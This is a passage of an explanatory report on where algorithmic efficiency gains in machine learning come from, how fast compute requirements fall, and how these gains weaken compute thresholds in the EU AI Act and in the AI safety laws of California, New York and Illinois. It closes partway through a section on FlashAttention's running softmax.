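# Where algorithmic progress in machine learning comes from, and which sources a regulator can reach

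## Compute-based rules and the efficiency gains that weaken them

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the improvement of training methods over time, which reduces the computation developers need to build an AI system of a given ability. Researchers derive better methods on paper, test ideas on small models, run very large experiments, collect and make better training data and, increasingly, let software search for improvements. The European Union and several American states now impose duties on AI developers according to how much computation went into a model. The amount set in such a law stays fixed until someone amends it, but developers can build increasingly capable models with that amount. What a regulator can do about this depends on where the gains come from, because a month-long experiment on a hundred thousand chips leaves very different traces from a method worked out on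 paper in an afternoon.

### What the rules count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a neural network. It is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its errors and slightly adjusts its numerical parameters, and nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 (or 1e25) is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

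FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware, while FLOP counts the total number of operations. People often confuse the two, even in official documents, according to a German trade article, Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Ten thousand chips that each sustain an illustrative 4×10^14 FLOP/s perform 4×10^18 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in its data, at 5×10^25 FLOP.

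Regulators mostly care about what a model can do, and compute is a useful stand-in mainly because it can be estimated before training, when there is no model to test. A developer has to reserve and pay for chips before a large run starts, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take. California's law, discussed below, relies on this by covering a developer who has begun training and intends to pass the threshold. Outsiders can also estimate compute. The EU's criteria for judging models, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, allow the cost, duration or energy consumption of training to substitute for an exact count.

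The other attraction of compute-based rules is that hardware can be traced. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a government can verify limits on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development takes thousands of them, and few firms make them. An inspector can look for chips in customs records, sales records and electricity bills, but a new algorithmic idea leaves no comparable records.

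Compute is also very unevenly spread. Kumar and Manning estimate that models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of the compute used to train notable released models in 2023. A high threshold can therefore cover most of the computation while affecting only a few companies.

### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply to a model or its developer. The main thresholds in current law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A compute cap, by contrast, limits the FLOP that an actor may use in a given period, or the hardware that it may own or use.

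The EU's AI Act uses the lower figure. Under the European Commission's copy of *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a general-purpose AI model falls into a special class, "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes such capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that stays below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider must then meet the duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

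- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

It must also notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The same page cites a lower threshold from the Commission's guidelines. A model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train counts as general-purpose, and its provider must provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments gave companies more time to comply with other parts of the act but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments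 Enter Into Force* (2026), did not change the general-purpose obligations.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Covered developers must publish a short transparency report when they deploy a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenues over $500 million, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks they find in their internal use of their models. Civil penalties reach $1 million per violation but apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that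 trains a model above the threshold has duties under the act but faces none of its fines.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a first version in 2025, then rewrote it to match California's law. The rewrite replaced a compute-based test for large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The new text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million test, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Unlike California's law, it also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons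 but nothing about the training run, even though the requirement resembles a licence.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it generally tracks the other two states' laws but also requires large developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports, and the audits start a year later.

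All four laws allow developers to train models of any size, but attach conditions (tests, documents, reports, audits) to models above a threshold. When a threshold becomes outdated, a capable model can appear without the testing and paperwork that a similar model would have needed a few years earlier.

### What an efficiency gain does to a threshold

The standard measure of a better method is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to match the old method's performance. If the old method needs 3×10^24 FLOP to reach some result and the new one needs 10^24, the gain is 3. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation, presents its writer's own views and not the organisation's. It calls this factor the compute efficiency gain and multiplies it by the compute used in training to get "effective compute". A developer who switches to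 the new method and still trains with 3×10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 9×10^24 FLOP, and gets roughly the model that the old method would have produced with that much compute.

This assumes that the gain is scale-invariant, meaning that it is the same at every size of training run. Other gains are scale-dependent. They usually grow as runs get larger, and when they do, a test on a small model will understate them.

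The same factor of 3 can take a model out of the EU's presumption. A model that used to take 3×10^25 FLOP to train was well inside it. With the new method, an equally capable model takes 10^25, and the presumption no longer applies because the law requires *more than* 10^25. Such gains also accumulate. The Epoch AI essay gives its writer's best guess that compute requirements fall about tenfold a year, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 50.

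Lawmakers anticipated this problem. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements make that necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, the first by 1 January 2027, and must favour tests that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. The California legislature also said that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Falling compute requirements would lead to roughly that situation.

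Amending a threshold is hard because spending on compute has also grown, so fast that more and more models exceed the existing thresholds. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. They forecast 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. A year later the journalist Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its figure and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The usual response to too many models crossing a threshold is to raise it. But that would remove the presumption from models that better methods have already made more capable, so the Commission cannot fix either problem by changing this number alone without making the other worse.

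### Where the gains come from

These gains come from four sources, which differ mainly in how much computing they need and who or what does the thinking.

*Theoretical research* finds a better method by derivation or analysis, before anyone trains a model to test it. A *small-scale experiment* tests ideas in training runs that each use less than 10^22 FLOP. A *large-scale experiment* includes at least one run above that, or requires a large cluster (for example, to test software that coordinates thousands of chips). In *automated algorithm discovery*, software, now often an AI agent, proposes methods, tests them and keeps the best.

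Better training data is another source of progress, and it does not fit neatly into any of the four. It includes filtering, synthetic text and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Epoch AI essay suggests that data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. If that is right, leaving it out would badly distort an account of where progress comes from.

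The line at 10^22 FLOP comes from one of the strictest published proposals, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and doesn't mark any change in the technology. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and require no approval below 10^22. Regulators are unlikely to examine a run for its size alone if even this treaty would allow it without approval. The table shows how far apart the various lines are, using the same illustrative chip as before.

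| Training compute | What applies above this line | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring (proposed treaty) | 10 |
| 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose model, if it generates language (EU guidelines) | 100 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban (proposed treaty) | 1,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk (EU) | 10,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Frontier model (California, New York) | 100,000 |

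Ten chips take up little space. The definition of small-scale experiments is based on the largest single run, not the total compute across runs. A team that trains a thousand models at 10^21 FLOP each is therefore still doing small-scale experiments, even though it has used 10^24 FLOP in total.

One innovation often passes through several of these sources. The Epoch AI essay lists rotary embeddings, which give a language model information about word order, among its examples of efficiency gains. Someone can work out the algebra for such a method on paper and try it on a model that trains overnight. A laboratory may then want to test it in an expensive run before using it in a flagship model, and an automated search may later find a better variant. The whole gain should not be credited to any one step, and for a regulator the useful question is whether any step was essential.

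### What it takes to reach the work

A regulator can reach an activity if it can see the activity, identify what it is, and lawfully stop it or attach conditions to it. An activity can pass any two of these tests and fail the third.

A regulator can't detect a derivation in a notebook. Even a large, conspicuous facility can be hard to identify by use. A regulator may know that a building holds 10,000 AI chips but not whether they are training a new model or answering questions from users of an old one. Chip monitoring in Scher and colleagues' scheme starts with distinguishing these two uses.

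The third test is whether a regulator has the legal authority to act. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they engage in academic research on AI models, so it would not apply to a university laboratory there even if the laboratory announced a large experiment in advance. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A published paper is perhaps the clearest case, because anyone can see it and any specialist can tell what it contains, yet none of the four laws gives an official the power to stop it.

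These tests can produce different results for the same method at different moments. A method's *point of use*, the training run in which a developer applies it, often comes months after its discovery and in a different place. If two people using ten rented chips find a method with a gain of 3, no regulator will notice. But a company that applies the method to a model that still takes 5×10^25 FLOP has to run tens of thousands of chips for weeks, under a law that already requires it to notify, test and report. A regulator that missed the discovery can still attach conditions to the model. All four laws work this way, and none places a duty on the discovery itself.

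This is a real advantage for the regulator, but it has two weaknesses. First, a FLOP count doesn't show which method a run uses. Two runs of 9×10^24 FLOP look alike from outside even if one yields a much more capable model, so someone has to test the finished model as well. Both runs fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so neither model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the duties for systemic risk apply only if an evaluation shows such capabilities or the Commission designates the model. Second, the run that applies a discovery shrinks as the compute requirement falls. A model that needs 10,000 of the illustrative chips for a month today will need 1,000 after a combined gain of 10, and ten after a combined gain of 1,000, when the run will be no easier to see than the experiment that produced the discovery.

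## How fast compute requirements fall, and how much depends on scale

According to the Epoch AI essay, estimates of how fast compute requirements fall range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including margins of error. Most central estimates are between 3-fold and 20-fold. Thin data explain part of the spread, but researchers also disagree about what the estimates measure. Experiments since 2025 suggest that much of the fall came from better training data and from a few older inventions that save more compute as training runs get larger. Researchers had previously read the fall as evidence that people were steadily inventing better methods.

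### Two ways of estimating the rate

The simplest way to measure how fast compute requirements fall is to pick a fixed ability, such as a score on a test, and track how quickly the least training compute needed to reach it falls. Hernandez and Brown did something like this for image recognition in 2020. They found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That is a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

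How fast compute requirements fall depends heavily on which ability one picks. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives results for several levels of accuracy on the same task. At 60% accuracy, the compute requirement halved every 7.72 months, or fell roughly threefold a year. At 88%, about the level of the best models at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would compound to a fall of about 250,000-fold a year. Absurd figures like this can arise when only a few models, released close together, have reached the chosen level. Estimates for language models have the same problem. According to the Epoch AI essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would amount to about 240 million-fold a year.

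The other approach is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model by its *loss*, an error score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text in standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. A lower loss is better. They started from an equation that earlier researchers had found to describe how loss falls as models grow:

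L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. E is the loss that no model can eliminate, and A, B, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

This equation has no term for dates, so they added the assumption that methods improve at a steady exponential rate. A parameter or token in a later year is then equivalent to several in an earlier year. In the equation, N becomes N × e^(a(Y−Y₀)) and D becomes D × e^(b(Y−Y₀)), where Y is the year of the model and Y₀ is a reference year. They estimated a and b from the data. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add, and the compute requirement falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

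In their preferred version, the requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The common figure of 3× a year comes from this estimate. By extrapolating it, they estimated that better methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. (Later authors usually attach the figure to 2012–2023, the years the dataset covers.) They called the extrapolation naive. No pair of models in their dataset showed a gain of even 10,000×, and they warned that recent innovations might do little for much smaller models. They also could not separate better methods from better data. If a new model needs fewer training tokens than an old one, the equation gives the same result whether the developer used cleaner text or a better design.

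### The published range

A single test is of limited use over long periods, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model scores 50% when the two are equal and more as its capability exceeds the difficulty. It then chooses the values that best fit 1,324 actual scores. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with both.

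Such a scale can be used to estimate how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier model's capability. The Epoch AI essay lists the resulting rates in a table with other estimates, including one from 2025 by Scher that tracks fixed abilities.

| Estimate | Approach | Yearly fall in compute requirement | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Fitted equation | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval) |
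| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Three variants | 6×, 10× and 20× | 2× to 400× across the three |
| Scher, 2025 | Fixed ability | 20× | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Writer's judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

The interval for the 2024 estimate is wider than the original one because it comes from a recalculation with updated data.

The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 3× applies only to *pre-training*, the initial and usually longest phase, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The 10× also covers *post-training*, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason through a problem before answering. The essay puts the gain from early reasoning models at about 10× on certain science and mathematics tests. But developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes, so nobody can fit a reliable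 trend. The essay calls the evidence shoddy but still considers a several-fold gain each year likely, partly because different approaches suggest it. It also cites gpt-oss-20b, a recent small model that took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores much higher on a broad knowledge test. That comparison suggests a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

The range matters a great deal for a fixed compute threshold. If compute requirements fall by a factor of 3 each year, a developer needs 243 times less compute for the same ability after five years, compared with 100,000 times less if they fall by a factor of 10.

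### Differences between laboratories

The 2024 equation contains the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can distort the result badly, and in either direction. To keep the algebra simple he looks only at the amount of training data and takes logarithms:

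ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − β ε

The new term, ε, is how much better a laboratory's methods are than that year's average. Researchers fitting the equation can't observe ε, so they have to leave it out. The rate of progress is β_year/β, the yearly improvement divided by the benefit of extra data.

Leaving ε out biases the estimates if ε is related to D, and laboratories probably consider the quality of their methods when they choose how much data to use. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the largest datasets, part of the effect of good methods is attributed to data, so β comes out too high and progress looks slower than it was. Alternatively, a laboratory with excellent methods may be able to lead the market with a modest dataset, while weaker rivals make up for their methods with more data. Extra data then seems to help very little, and a year's progress in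 methods looks enormous because matching it would seem to take a vast amount of data.

Whitfill gives one piece of evidence about which case applies. Experiments that vary the amount of data but keep the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. If this bias explained the whole difference, the fit would overstate the growth rate about ninefold. Applied to the whole estimate, that correction would turn a yearly tripling of efficiency into a gain of about 13% a year. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

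He also ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates of the real models and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much he assumed the simulated laboratories differ. The problem affects almost any estimate that relies on models whose developers chose their own compute and methods. One way to avoid this is to run experiments in which the researcher chooses both.

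### Testing the components one by one

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind to find out which innovations could add up to 22,000×. Their main comparison is between two language model designs. The LSTM, a leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now dominant, uses a mechanism called attention to relate all the tokens in a passage to each other, and can process them in parallel.

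They began with ablations, in which a researcher swaps one component of a model for an older one and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Their test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than commercial models. The gains were modest:

- 1.87× from normalising the signals inside the network (keeping them within a steady range) before the attention step instead of after it, and 1.09× from a newer way of normalising them;
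- 1.67× from AdamW, the now standard procedure for adjusting parameters, over an older one;
- 1.44× from rotary embeddings;
- 1.17× from a newer activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input;
- less than 1.05× from the choice of schedule for how fast the model learns.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, predicts a total of 21.7×, but the team measured 7.9× when they compared a modern Transformer directly with an LSTM. When they reverted four components of the Transformer at once, they measured 1.33×, although multiplication predicts 3.55×. Their explanation is that the parts of a modern model suit each other, so an old part reduces efficiency more among new parts than it did in the model it came from. The measured totals are a little uncertain. They come from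 curves fitted across models of several sizes, and individual training runs give 5.9× instead of 7.9×, and 2.7× instead of 1.33×.

Including generous estimates from other studies for innovations the team didn't test (2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better data and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens) brings the total to about 76×, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

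### Gains that grow with compute

A possible explanation is that the gains were larger in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and measured how fast loss fell as compute rose. After subtracting 1.9 for the loss that no model can eliminate, they estimated that each tenfold increase in compute cut the remaining loss by about 19% for the modern Transformer and about 14% for the LSTM. Loss fell at almost the same rate for the Transformer with the four old components as for the modern one.

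The gains from the four component changes therefore barely depend on scale, at least at these sizes, while the gain from moving from the LSTM to the Transformer does depend on it. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a mediocre Transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one.

The team then extended the two curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer yields a 352× gain. Switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule, two recipes for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data, yields another 3.7×, which also depends on scale. The team calculated this second gain from published equations, assuming that developers followed the first rule and then the second, though for many models nobody knows whether they did. The scale-invariant changes, including the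 2× for mixture-of-experts, together contribute another 2.6×.

Together these give a total of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Earlier versions of the paper had other totals, such as the 6,930× in the conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues. The 22,000× figure is still 6.5 times the current total. Better data, many small innovations, or error in the extrapolation could account for the difference.

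A made-up example shows how such a gain works. Let C be the compute that a project would need with the old method, and suppose that the gain from the new method is

f(C) = (C/10^15)^0.35

A project that would have needed C FLOP with the old method needs only C/f(C) with the new one, where f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at that scale. At 10^15 FLOP the gain is 1, so the new method saves nothing. At 10^18 FLOP the gain is about 11, so a small team needs only 9×10^16 FLOP. At 1.3×10^22 FLOP it is about 310, so a large company needs only 4×10^19 FLOP. The company's gain is nearly 30 times the team's, although both use the same published method.

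Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods may have made training at 10^16 FLOP only about 20× more efficient. Chips that double in performance every two years would have improved 32× over the same period.

### Why the measured rate depends on the reference

When gains depend on scale, measured progress also depends on what new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend in which training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If C in the made-up example grows at that pace, f(C) grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 1.64, each year. Comparing new models with the old method will then show a gain of about 64% a year, even though nobody has invented anything since the first year.

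The paper contains a real example of this, using Transformers with mixture-of-experts, a design that divides parts of the network into many sub-networks and activates only a few of them for each token. If developers train these models with more compute every year and change nothing else, the models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, a growth rate of zero. Both measurements are correct, but a high rate relative to a design that nobody uses any more gives developers little information about what next year's methods will add to this year's.

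A compute threshold's usefulness depends on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed ability falls, and scale-dependent gains don't lower that requirement steadily. In the made-up example, an ability that took 10^22 FLOP with the old method takes about 3.5×10^19 once developers switch. The requirement then stays there until someone finds another method or better data, however large the biggest models become. If much of the 22,000× gain arose this way, extrapolating it at 3× a year would overstate how quickly models of a given ability fall below a threshold. Tracking the model that reaches a given ability with the least compute avoids this problem, and the resulting estimates are among the highest. But this approach relies on few models, and many of those that used the least compute may owe a lot to better data or distillation.

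*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats scale dependence as conclusively shown and describes an extreme form of it. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. In the extreme form, capability equals min(A, T) × T. Better methods raise capability as long as A is below T, but if compute stops growing, capability can't exceed T², no matter how good the methods get. The truth presumably lies between the two formulas, but existing experiments can't show where.

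### How far to trust the extrapolation

"Conclusively" is too strong for experiments of this size. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, according to the Epoch AI essay. The headline figure therefore depends on extending the curves over about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in slope becomes a large error in the total. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total of 3,360× then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they did not hold that loss fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in all these cases, so that conclusion is more robust than the total.

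The slopes also depend on how well the team tuned each design. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might keep up at larger scales, which would shrink the gap. But the team trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers have a particular advantage on long passages, as Ho and colleagues noted in 2024. Testing with longer text might therefore have widened the gap.

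The estimate for mixture-of-experts is also weak. The paper counts it as a constant 2× gain, based on earlier studies, but cites newer work suggesting that the gain may grow with scale if developers also increase the number of experts. A growing gain would raise the total and undermine the example of zero progress relative to ordinary Transformers, which requires the gain to stay at 2×.

The study covers only pre-training innovations through 2023. Much of the improvement since then has come from reinforcement learning and reasoning, and the experiments didn't test how those gains change with scale. The Epoch AI essay adds that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain this, because their gains grow only when compute does.

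### A second set of experiments

Scale dependence has some support from a separate group at the University of Chicago. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish "compute-independent" innovations, which help models of every size, from "compute-dependent" ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. They class the Transformer and mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent and, from published results, estimate gains of 20–50× and 7–11× respectively. They class rotary embeddings and layer normalisation as compute-independent and estimate gains of about 1.7× each.

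They then trained versions of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows the compute-equivalent gain of each change over the unmodified model. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
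| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention organises the attention calculation to suit the chip's memory. It shortened training time by about a fifth to a third without reducing the number of operations, so it barely counts as a compute-equivalent gain.

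These results fit the proposed classes only loosely. The two compute-dependent changes became less harmful in the larger model, but neither made training more efficient at either size. The combined gain from the three supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline were real and continued, those changes would also depend on scale, but would help small developers most. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team stopped every run after 50,000 steps, whereas full training of the standard nanoGPT model takes about 600,000.

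Multi-query attention attracted the most criticism. It lets parts of the attention mechanism share stored information, which saves memory when a finished model generates text. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an essay by one of the group's members, called it a great example of a compute-dependent innovation. A commenter on Josephson's repost of the essay replied that the technique exists to make finished models cheaper to run, which the experiments had not measured. The technique's failure to improve training in a small model is therefore weak evidence about whether its real benefit depends on scale. The commenter added that a simple calculation of memory use would have predicted the benefit in large models.

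This objection is sound. According to Sanderson and colleagues, even the paper that introduced multi-query attention found almost no change in training speed, though it found a twelvefold speed-up in one part of text generation. The critic also complained that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent innovation in the tests. That is no longer true, because the current version includes sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others. The critic's more general point, which also applies to Gundlach's results, is that a gain that grows with scale may grow predictably, in which case a careful researcher can detect it in small models.

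### Better data

Neither group experimented with training data. An experiment from September 2026 varied both data and methods to compare the gains from each. The experimenters took one publicly documented model recipe (the model's design and training procedure) for each year from 2019 to 2025, beginning with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, and one public text collection for each of the same years. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text collection, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, which isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

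At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced compute requirements by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51× a year. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced them by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24× a year. The 2019 data was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 data comes from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a model trained to recognise text that improves other models.

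Changing data and recipe together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, about half the 3× of the 2024 estimate. Over six years this comes to roughly 15×, well below the 44× obtained by multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7×. Gundlach's ablations showed the same pattern. The experimenters describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding separate effects for data and recipe explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But that claim is about scores, and gains that add up in a score need not multiply in compute.

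They also give several reasons why the balance may be different in large models:

- A small model has little capacity, so it matters a great deal what goes into it. A large one can absorb mediocre text with less harm.
- Strict filtering leaves less text, and a large model would have to go through it dozens of times, which works worse than a bigger collection of lower average quality.
- Many changes to recipes exist to keep very large or very long training runs from failing, and a small run can't show that benefit.

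The results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which contains many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the 2019 web pages, probably because the benchmarks test ordinary English prose. The experiment also left out synthetic text, material written by paid experts and all post-training.

Evidence from somewhat larger runs is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP that claims a tenfold gain for its authors' own new collection, while most of the older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another. The Epoch AI essay gives other reasons to think data matter. At 10× a year, efficiency should have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to attribute to design changes alone. Developers also spend billions of dollars on data. Yet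 some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic text still show rapid progress. Better data probably explain a large part of the progress, and perhaps the largest part for small models, but nobody has measured their share for the biggest models.

### The four sources after these findings

Theoretical research, small-scale experiments, large-scale experiments and automated discovery are four ways of finding better methods, but they can't account for the whole yearly rate of algorithmic progress, because part of that rate requires no new discovery. When a company trains a Transformer with ten times more compute than before, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows. An analyst who compares the two will record that growth as algorithmic progress, even though the company achieved it by buying chips.

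Researchers can improve training data by the same means as any other method. To build a better filter for web pages, they can reason about what makes text useful, train small models on several versions of a collection, or leave the comparison to an automated search. But the filter also needs text, which someone has to scrape, license or commission. Obtaining that text can produce contracts, invoices and network traffic, whereas a new formula for normalisation doesn't. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, according to the Epoch AI essay.

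The number of innovations from each source is also a poor guide to its importance. In Gundlach's reconstruction, two changes account for 88% of the gain at 2023 scale, and the move to the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. A source that produced dozens of useful refinements may have contributed less than one that produced a single architecture. The proportions are different for small models, because the Transformer brings a smaller gain there while the refinements have the same modest value at any size. At 10^19 FLOP, better data contributed more than all the changes to recipes since 2019.

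## Theoretical research

Researchers can sometimes make training cheaper by working through the mathematics of a method that developers already use. They may find a quicker way to calculate the same result, such as FlashAttention, or a formula for a setting that developers used to find by trial and error, such as maximal update parametrisation. Neither team needed a training run to derive its method, but both trained models afterwards to check that it helped.

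### Computing attention with less memory traffic

In attention, a Transformer scores how relevant each token in a passage is to every token, including itself, so a passage of N tokens has N × N scores. A function called softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for a token is a weighted average of the information from all the tokens, using those weights.

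Chips can often do the arithmetic faster than they can move the numbers to and from memory. The A100, a common AI chip in 2022, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. Each of its 108 processors also has 192 kilobytes of nearby memory that is about ten times faster. Standard software writes the whole table of scores to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, then writes out the weights and reads those back too, which leaves the processors idle for much of this time.

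Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided storing the table at all. Their method works through the scores in blocks that fit in the fast memory. The difficulty is that softmax divides every entry in a row by a sum over the whole row, which the chip doesn't know until it has seen the last block. The solution is a running softmax. For each row the chip keeps the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of e^(score − m) over the scores so far. (Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from getting too large and doesn't change the weights.) When a new block arrives, the chip updates both:

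m_new = max(m_old, m_block)

ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + e^(m_block − m_new) × ℓ_block

If the first block contains the scores 1 and 2, then m is 2 and ℓ is e^(−1) + e^0, or about 1.368. The second block contains 4 and 3, so its maximum is 4 and its sum is also 1.368. The maximum across both blocks is 4, so the chip multiplies the first block's sum by e^(−2) to get 0.185, and the total is 1.553. Computing the sum from all four scores at once gives the same number. The chip rescales its partial output to match, and after the last block it has the exact attention result.

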